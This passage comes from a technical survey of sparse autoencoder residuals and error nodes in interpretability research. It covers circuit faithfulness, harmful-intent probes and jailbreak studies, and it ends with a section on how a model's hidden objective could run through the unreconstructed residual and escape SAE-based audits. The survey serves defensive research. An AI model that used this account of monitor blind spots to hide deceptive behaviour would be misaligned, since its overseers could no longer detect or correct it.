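One remedy is to train on the relevant domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained medical SAEs that explained up to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's. These SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope features that the paper lists for comparison include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

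Some of the 20 per cent advantage may come from memorisation. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens from a collection of roughly 50 million, which leaves little separate text for testing. Their largest dictionaries had about a million features, or one for every 47 training tokens. A test on medical text from another source would show how much of the advantage remains on new text.

### Training a second SAE on the residual

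Koriagin and colleagues keep the original SAE fixed and train a small second SAE to predict its residual from activations on the new domain. The second SAE is a model error model, but with features a person could try to label. Unlike Ljung, they use the error model to repair the original SAE, by adding the predicted residual to its reconstruction.

Each second SAE had 1,024 features, used about five per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from its domain. It had no constant term, so it added nothing when none of its features was active. The table gives the FVU on Qwen.

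| Text | Original SAE | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Chemistry | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 0.55 | 0.28 |

On Russian text, about five extra features per token removed half of the residual. The model's loss with the reconstruction inserted fell from 4.72 to 2.06, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 to 13 per cent. The original residual must therefore have contained a lot of structure that matters to the model's predictions. Some of that structure could be simple, though. If all Russian activations were shifted in the same direction, one feature that was always active could correct the shift without representing any particular concept.

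The FVU on general text barely changed, staying at 0.28. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates gave a better fit there (an FVU of 0.15) but raised the FVU on general text to 0.49. Adding 1,024 new features to the original dictionary and training only those did about as well on UN debates as the second SAE, at a slightly higher L0. The benefit seems to come mostly from leaving the old features unchanged, rather than from using the residual as the target.

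The UN debates are a warning against relying on residual size. The original SAE did almost as well on them as on general text, yet the second SAE removed about a quarter of the residual. An auditor who looked only for unusually large residuals would have skipped this domain. Training a separate second SAE on general text would show how much of that quarter any five extra features could remove.

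## Unexplained nodes in circuit diagrams

A second SAE can describe part of the residual in features, but researchers who trace how features affect one another usually take the simpler approach of drawing the whole residual as a single unlabelled error node. The diagram then reproduces the network's output exactly, and researchers can measure how much of that output depends on unlabelled nodes.

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, drawn as nodes connected by arrows. A circuit made only of features would pass the SAE's reconstruction to later layers. An error node adds back what the reconstruction misses, which restores the true activation. This gives an exact match for any SAE, so the match isn't evidence of a good explanation. Even an SAE that returned zero for every token would match, because its error nodes would contain the whole activation.

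### Measuring the importance of a node

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, drew circuits of this kind for Pythia-70M. They studied subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They measured a node's importance by its indirect effect, which compares two inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers":

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{clean} \mid a = a_{patch}\big) - m(x_{clean})$$

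Here $m$ is a score such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The experimenter runs the model on the clean input but gives node $a$ the value it has on the other input. If $m$ is −3 for "The teacher" and rises to −1 when one feature takes its value from "The teachers", that feature's indirect effect is 2. For an error node, the experimenter swaps in the residual from the other input.

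Measuring every node's effect exactly would take one run per node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient of $m$ at each node by the change in the node's value. Marks and colleagues found that this works well except in the early layers, where it underestimates the effects. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the node's two values.

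To test a whole circuit, they used its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The full model's score is $m(M)$. The experimenter measures the circuit's score, $m(C)$, after setting every node outside the circuit to its average over the task's sentences. The empty circuit's score, $m(\varnothing)$, is measured with every node in the model set to its average. If the scores are 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

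Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Neuron circuits, which need no error nodes, took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison favours the feature circuits because each error node counts as one node but is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that removing the error nodes in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model". Removing those for attention and MLP outputs disrupted it less, probably because each of these outputs adds only one part to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits can be sparse too, which would avoid the problem of error nodes.

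A circuit small enough to read may leave out most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues hand-labelled an 86-node circuit for sentences with a relative clause, and its faithfulness was 0.21.

### A grammar task in Gemma

In 2025, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, investigated what the error nodes in such a circuit do. The team used Gemma 2 2B, the Gemma Scope SAEs and unfinished sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should prefer "go" to "goes". The team calls its results preliminary and partial.

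The team first had to deal with many faithfulness values that fell far outside the range from 0 to 1. It had calculated faithfulness separately for each sentence, using a formula that divides by the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's. That gap can be tiny when the model's prediction of the verb is uncertain. If the full model scores 0.3 and the empty circuit 0.2, a circuit that scores 0.7 has a faithfulness of 5.

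The team therefore kept only the sentences on which the full model scored above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. With this filter, the mean faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even that average is misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. The filter would have been less necessary if the team had averaged the scores over sentences before dividing, as Marks and colleagues do. The results below apply only to the third of sentences on which Gemma was most confident.

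In the main experiment, the team replaced the residual-stream error nodes on the last token with their averages at every layer except the final two. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13. The team then restored some features to their values from the undisturbed run, leaving the error nodes at their averages. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone made little difference.

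This suggests that much of what the error nodes contribute passes through a small set of labelled features before it affects the verb. That would help auditors a little, because they could miss the early steps of a computation and still see its result. However, the experiment covered only one grammar task and left the error nodes in the last two layers untouched. The team found that those nodes responded quite differently to the restoration.

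The recovery is weaker evidence about what the error nodes contain. The restored features presumably encode that the subject is plural, so restoring them might repair almost any earlier damage. A useful control would disturb the same layers with a random change of equal size and then restore the same 25 features. If faithfulness recovered just as well, the result would show that those features matter for the verb, but nothing specific about the error nodes.

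The team also removed the error nodes from a few neighbouring layers at a time, which did little harm in the early layers. Removing them from eight neighbouring layers did much more harm, especially in layers 11 to 18, where faithfulness fell to about 0.3. Removing features over equally wide ranges did less damage, even when those features had a larger total estimated effect. Some of layers 11 to 18 may not be important, because the team removed the error nodes from all eight together. Removing error nodes from only a few layers may also understate their effect, because other parts of a network can compensate for a small deletion.

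### Three explanations for the error nodes

The team hypothesises that the network assembles the "plural subject" feature over several layers. Each SAE reads only one layer, so it might capture the finished feature but not the intermediate steps, which would end up in the residual. The restoration result fits this hypothesis, but the recovery was incomplete in most versions, so the team thinks the hypothesis can explain only part of what the error nodes do.

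The SAEs could also lack features for some of the concepts involved. Restoring the later features would then work just as well, since the missing concepts would feed into them. The team doubts this, because about twelve SAEs in a row would have to miss the same concepts in a very common grammatical task. But these failures would not be independent, which weakens the argument. The Gemma Scope SAEs share a design and a random seed, and the residual stream carries much the same content from one layer to the next.

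A third possibility is that removing the error nodes harms the model only by producing unfamiliar activations. The indirect effects suggest this isn't the full explanation. Swapping in the residual from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject pushes the model towards the opposite verb, which a general disruption wouldn't do consistently. The residual must therefore contain some information about the sentence, but this needn't be a missing concept, because the swap also transfers whatever part of a known feature the SAE underestimated.

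The data can't distinguish gradual assembly from missing features. The team hoped to tell them apart with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers together, but too many of their features never activated. An easier step would be to remove the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual separately, using the split that Engels and colleagues proposed.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoders in place of the MLP sublayers. It compared ordinary per-layer transcoders with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

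Without error nodes, the best cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the error nodes for the prompt they are studying. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their original values. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions, one for each arrow in the diagram.

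Error nodes in these graphs have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader who follows the arrows back from the output has to stop at any error node they reach. Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere". The circuits of Marks and colleagues do have arrows into error nodes, so a reader can at least see which features influence them.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a reader can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node to add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$, and the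 total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from a feature and 20 per cent from an error node. The feature gets 80 per cent of its input from a token and 20 per cent from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt, with ten million features in each case:

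| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types of transcoder leave almost the same share unexplained at each step, so the gap in their replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each type lost a constant share at every step, the replacement scores would be $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the measured scores. The match could be partly luck because the prompts differ.

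Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the steps the network takes. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the network does work through such a chain, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. A graph can therefore have a higher replacement score but describe the network less accurately.

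Imitating the model's predictions more closely doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score. In a review with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 on the model's predictions. With every transcoder inserted and no error nodes, the KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. They also write that error nodes are often "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits.

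Pruning a graph adds to what it leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes in each graph and count whatever they remove as error. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting.

Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept. They still found interesting mechanisms in many graphs, but not in one safety-related case, where the model refused a request for password-searching malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They note that such text is unlike the transcoder's usual input. Attackers often use unusual text, so the graphs may be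 least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

### Error nodes in a study of jailbreaks

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat. On ten samples, the mean KL divergence between the predictions of the model and those of its transcoder version was 46.96 without error nodes and 0.0014 with them. They concluded that error nodes are necessary for a faithful graph.

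The second figure is small because an error node adds back exactly what the transcoder missed. The divergence should be zero apart from rounding, however bad the transcoder is, so the figure confirms that the code works but doesn't measure how good the features are.

The first figure is more informative, and it is extremely high. Guessing evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.4, so the transcoder version must have been confidently wrong. The GPT-2 transcoders in Lindsey and colleagues' review had a divergence of 0.33 before fine-tuning, also with all of them inserted at once. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the Llama transcoders. One possible cause is that they had only 4,096 features per layer, no more than the number of entries in the activation. Errors may also have built up over the 32 layers.

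Four of the 30 attacks in Wagle and colleagues' study succeeded. In each of these cases, they deleted the three features that had increased most under the attack, but the model never went back to refusing. They infer that the attacks spread their effects over many features. Alternatively, much of the relevant computation may have run through the error nodes, where deleting a feature couldn't stop it.

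### When the experimenter changes something

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that a model rebuilt from transcoders and error terms matches the original on only one input, because the error terms are specific to that input. If an experimenter changes a feature early in the network, the true error at later layers changes too, but the error nodes in the graph stay the same.

The residual can change much more than the activation does. For example, suppose an SAE can use only one of two perpendicular features, and the activation is (1.00, 0.98). The SAE keeps the first feature and leaves a residual of (0, 0.98). If the first entry drops to 0.95, the SAE switches to the second feature, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 0.98) and the residual becomes (0.95, 0). The activation has moved by 0.05, while the reconstruction and the residual have each moved by about 1.4 in nearly opposite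 directions. An experimenter who adds the old residual to the new reconstruction gets (0, 1.96) instead of the true activation, (0.95, 0.98).

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models and found that deleting one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The standard attribution graph predicts the effect of a deletion by assuming that the same features stay active. Li's version works out which features will be active after the deletion, and it cut the median error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair.

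But when Li inserted the predicted strengths into Pythia-70M and kept the old residual, the better feature predictions gave worse predictions of the verb. The average error was 0.285 for Li's version, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for a baseline that assumed no effect. The experiment left out the change in the residual, which in the real model cancels most of the sudden switch between features.

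An error node may contain features that are in the SAE's dictionary but narrowly missed being selected on that token. An auditor who finds an influential error node could check these near misses before concluding that the dictionary lacks a concept.

Reproducing the output also doesn't prove that a graph shows the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in the original model and its rebuilt version. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

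### Decomposing the weights instead

Some researchers decompose the network's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

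$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent measures how far its input extends along one direction, $V_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $U_c$. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs on each token. Training favours decompositions that need few subcomponents and that still work when the others are partly or fully deleted.

The remainder $\Delta$ differs from an SAE's residual in a useful way. The residual is a new vector on every token, whereas $\Delta$ is one fixed matrix for each weight matrix, whatever the input. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it to be small and unimportant, and measured the model's loss without it:

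| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 |
| The same, with unneeded subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 |
| Only the subcomponents marked as needed | 2.94 |

$\Delta$ has little effect on average, but an explanation of one token uses only about 205 of roughly 10,000 active subcomponents, and the rest form a second remainder. Omitting this remainder raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. It is easier to investigate than an error node because it consists of separate subcomponents that a person can try to label.

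Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unneeded parts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so weakening some combinations of parts marked as unimportant can wreck the output. This may matter less in practice, because the search picks very particular combinations that an investigator would be unlikely to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an unlimited search can exploit tiny, accidental interactions between parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

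They also use the subcomponents to draw attribution graphs, which they say aren't full explanations. A graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them. Suppose two features each add up the strengths of A and B. One activates when the total exceeds 1, and the other when it exceeds 0.5. On a text where A and B both have a strength of 1, the two features have identical incoming arrows. On a text with only A, still at a strength of 1, the second feature activates and the first doesn't. Someone who had seen only the graph for the first text couldn't have predicted this difference.

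Lindsey and colleagues' review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. To get from the trace to the algorithm, researchers would need to know how the parts combine at each nonlinear step. Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of those steps, and they say nobody could compute the model's output from their graphs alone.

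## Whether signs of harmful intent survive reconstruction

A monitor can detect harmful requests without a full explanation of the network, as long as the activations contain a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Google DeepMind tested whether such a signal survives an SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Using the reconstruction barely reduced the probes' performance on familiar prompts, but reduced it noticeably more on unfamiliar ones.

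### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They expected SAE features to help most on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

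The training set had 4,046 prompts, combining harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. The team added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to some of the harmful requests and rewrote others to be harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and rewrites, and included harmless prompts that look toxic.

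Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe on the raw layer 20 activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw-activation probe.

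They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes trained on the activations, presumably measured in AUROC.

| SAE | Training prompts | New familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 would lower the score on unfamiliar prompts to about 0.95. The probe would then rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons, instead of at most once in 1,000. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

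The comparison slightly favours the raw activations, because the team used SAE features to clean the data for every probe. A feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless collection contained questions.

### Three explanations for the shortfall

A probe on SAE features could do worse than one on the activation because the signal is in the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The signal could also be in the features but spread over more of them than the probe can use. Or the probe could overfit by learning differences that hold only in the training data.

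Spreading probably explains some of the trouble with single features, but it can't explain why probes do worse on reconstructions, because a reconstruction combines all the active features. The remaining explanations are overfitting and information lost in the residual. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. Losing the residual can change which prompts score higher on a linear probe, because the probe's score for an activation is the sum of its scores for the reconstruction and the residual. Suppose a harmful prompt with a new jailbreak scores 1 on the reconstruction and 2 on the residual, while an alarming but harmless prompt scores 2 and −1. The harmful prompt scores higher on the full activation, by 3 to 1, but lower on the reconstruction alone.

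However, the team trained a new probe on the reconstructions, and it separated familiar prompts almost perfectly. The probe may have learned a direction that works only for those prompts, even though the reconstructions contain a better one. A researcher could test this by training the same kind of probe separately on the activations, the reconstructions and the residuals, first using only familiar prompts and then with the unfamiliar kinds included.

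| Cause of the shortfall | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Signal in the residual | The reconstruction probe still falls short after training on the unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
| Signal spread over many features | Probes on a few features fall short, but the reconstruction probe matches the activation probe |
| Overfitting | The reconstruction probe catches up once it trains on the unfamiliar kinds |

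Nobody seems to have published this full comparison, which would also need controls. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 entries, and a linear probe with that many inputs can usually separate up to about 7,000 prompts even if their labels are random. A perfect score on 4,046 training prompts is therefore no evidence of a real signal, and training the probe on shuffled labels would confirm this. The number of inputs should also match, so a probe on 20 features should be compared with a probe on 20 principal components. The residual needs rescaling too, because its values are small and a penalty on large weights makes small inputs harder for the probe to use.

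How much worse a probe does on the reconstruction than on the original activations matters more than how well it does on the residual. A perfect score on the residual wouldn't prove that the reconstruction had lost anything, because the SAE could underestimate a known feature and leave part of it in the residual for the probe to detect.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) makes part of this comparison for images. Its detector of abnormal images scored an average AUROC of 0.872 over 40 categories, and 0.837 when it used only the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE learned its dictionary from a calibration set, so anything unlike that set could easily have ended up in the residual.

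The FVU can't show whether a particular signal survives. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 while each preserves some linear signal better than the other. For example, an activation might carry two independent signals of equal variance, only one of which a harmful-intent probe needs. An SAE that loses a tenth of that signal would have the same FVU as an SAE that loses a tenth of the other.

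Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve linear signals in general. This cut the distortion of those signals by about 11 per cent without raising the reconstruction error, so the training objective causes some of the distortion. A similar change to an SAE for Pythia didn't improve probes that used only a few features.

Longer training might not recover a missing concept either. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), even an optimal dictionary can leave a concept in the residual if, for each feature, the concept's strength varies widely on inputs where that feature is inactive.

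### Probes on 113 datasets

Probes on SAE features also did poorly in a much broader test, so the problem may not be specific to harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tried them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

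With many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will score best on some dataset by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test score. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also didn't beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts.

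One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with English sentences for training and French ones for testing. A feature for living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The French signal could be in other features or in the residual, and a probe on the French residuals would help to show which. An auditor who had read only English examples could likewise label a feature "harmful request" without noticing that it misses harmful requests in other languages.

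Accidental differences in the training data explain only a little of this weakness. The team had an AI model rank the eight features in a probe by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. Scores on unfamiliar prompts rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than they had dropped. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes more of the weakness to the dictionary. In its controlled tests on new combinations of concepts, a better search for feature strengths didn't close the gap, because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

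Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes did better using SAEs with a higher L0, while dictionary size made little difference. A higher L0 leaves a smaller residual, but it also reduces the mixing of concepts that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0, so either effect could explain the result.

The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of tasks instead of 2.2 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could also combine tokens. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that tests with clean labels and little change in the data may understate the value of SAE probes. That concern is reasonable, but the team did include wrong labels and unfamiliar prompts.

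Sam Marks, who worked on the feature circuits described earlier, raised a stronger objection in the comments under the DeepMind report. Marks argued that even an SAE with perfect features and no residual might not produce better sparse probes, because these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. This seems right, so a failed probe on 20 features is poor evidence about the residual. The objection doesn't apply to the probes on whole reconstructions, which makes their loss of 0.048 more informative.

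### Latent scaling

Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then train it further to chat and refuse some requests. If a feature appears only in the chat version, the extra training may have created it, or the decomposition may have missed it in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called latent scaling to distinguish these two possibilities.

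A crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$ but a separate direction for each model. If the base direction has almost no length, the feature appears to be new in the chat model. But an L1 penalty in training can also shrink a weak base direction to zero, which leaves the concept in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct.

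Latent scaling takes the feature's chat direction, $d_j$, and finds the multiple of the feature that best fits a target $y_i$ on each input $i$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j - y_i\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,(d_j \cdot y_i)}{\|d_j\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

To test the residual, Minder and colleagues set the target to the activation minus the contributions of every feature except $j$. They calculate $\beta_j$ for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the base model's residual doesn't contain the concept, and a ratio near 1 means that it contains as much of the concept as the chat model does.

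Suppose $d_j$ has length 1 and the feature's strengths on four inputs are 2, 0, 1 and 0. If the base target's components along $d_j$ are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, then $\beta_j$ is $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5)/(4+1) = 0.5$. If the chat target's components are 2, 0, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives 1, so the ratio of base to chat is 0.5. The 0.3 has no effect because the feature is inactive on that input.

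A second ratio uses each model's reconstruction as the target, to check whether other features already represent the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the chat model only if its residual ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most did not meet both criteria. Some had residual ratios of up to about 0.5, so the base model's residual already contained part of the concept. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided this problem.

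A high ratio doesn't show that the base model used the concept. A different concept could also produce a high ratio if its direction overlaps with this one's and it tends to occur on the same inputs.

Minder and colleagues then measured how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on each part. They combined one model's reconstruction with the other's residual and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over full responses, the chat reconstruction with the base residual removed 59 per cent of the KL divergence that base activations caused. The chat residual with the base reconstruction removed slightly more. Near the start of a response, the reconstruction did much better, removing 78 per cent, while the residual did worse by a factor of more than two.

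The residual therefore contains much of what chat training changed, but not necessarily in the form of missing concepts. If KL grows with the square of the change, as it does for small changes, and the features and residual have unrelated effects, the shares of KL that each removes on its own should add up to about 100 per cent. Over full responses, they added up to more. This suggests that the residual partly shifts the predictions in the same direction as the features, which would happen if the crosscoder underestimated the strengths of some features.

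A researcher could also apply the formula to harmful intent by replacing $f_j$ with the harmful and harmless labels, centred on zero, and $d_j$ with the direction of a probe that works on raw activations. The coefficient for the activation would then equal the sum of the coefficients for the reconstruction and the residual. If the reconstruction's coefficient were 0.7 and the residual's were 0.3, the residual would hold 30 per cent of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction.

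### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher could name in advance. They argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified. In one example, researchers used an SAE to find which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods such as prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In another example, researchers applied an SAE to the human ratings used to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

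Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it to discover concepts. Researchers who find a concept this way can then label the texts directly and check whether the pattern is real, without using the feature again.

That protects against false discoveries but not against missed ones. If a concept is in the residual, it never appears on the list of features, so the researcher has no reason to check for it. For a known concept with labelled examples, an auditor can train a probe on the whole activation, so whatever the SAE leaves out doesn't matter. The residual is a more serious problem for unknown concepts, the case for which Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs.

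Many of the concerns in AI safety fall in between. Marks guesses that only about 35 per cent of the value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more of it to come from cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. The two usually give the same answer, so it's hard to train a probe to tell them apart using labelled answers. Features might help, provided the distinction isn't in the residual. Another commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice, since people could put a lot of effort into creating the right examples.

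### Detection without harmful examples

Newer attacks may not resemble the harmful examples available for training a probe. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe prompts and flag anything unusual. They group safe prompts that have similar SAE features. One detector keeps only the most common features and measures how far a new prompt is from the centre of the nearest group.

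The other detector treats a large residual as a warning sign. It learns which features to use for each group, adjusts the SAE slightly for that group, and measures how much of a new activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. The table gives AUROC for both detectors, for a standard measure of distance from typical safe activations (Mahalanobis distance), and for a linear probe trained with harmful examples.

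| Model | Feature distance | Residual size | Mahalanobis | Probe with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

These are good results for detectors fitted without any harmful prompts, although the probe is better on every model. The features explain only part of this performance, since the better SAE detector beats Mahalanobis distance by just 0.003 on Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal performance when they also calibrate the detectors on a small amount of unsafe data, about 1 per cent.

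The residual in the second detector is larger than an ordinary SAE's because it includes every feature that the group doesn't normally need. A harmful prompt could trigger the detector just by activating well-understood features that are rare among similar safe prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that harmful content lies outside the dictionary. Measuring the full SAE's residual on the same prompts would show how much of the detector's residual comes from content that no feature describes.

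## Testing whether a hidden behaviour runs through the residual

The harmful-intent probes test for harm in a user's request. An auditor may also worry that the model has a hidden behaviour of its own, such as pursuing an objective it denies having. This behaviour could run through the residual without making the residual noticeably larger. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and challenged auditors to find them, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these behaviours depended on the residual.

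### How little variance a behaviour needs

Suppose an activation has a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions. Each dimension then has a variance of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.022. A yes-or-no signal along one dimension adds 0.032 if the behaviour is about to occur and subtracts 0.032 if it isn't. If both cases are equally common, the signal has a variance of 0.001. An SAE that misses it completely has an FVU only about 0.1 percentage points higher than one that captures it.

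The signal is still easy to read. It lies 1.41 standard deviations from zero, so if the rest of the activation is Gaussian, the sign of that one dimension gives the right answer about 92 per cent of the time. More generally, for a signal with a share $s$ of the variance in a layer with $D$ equally used dimensions,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{sD}\big)$$

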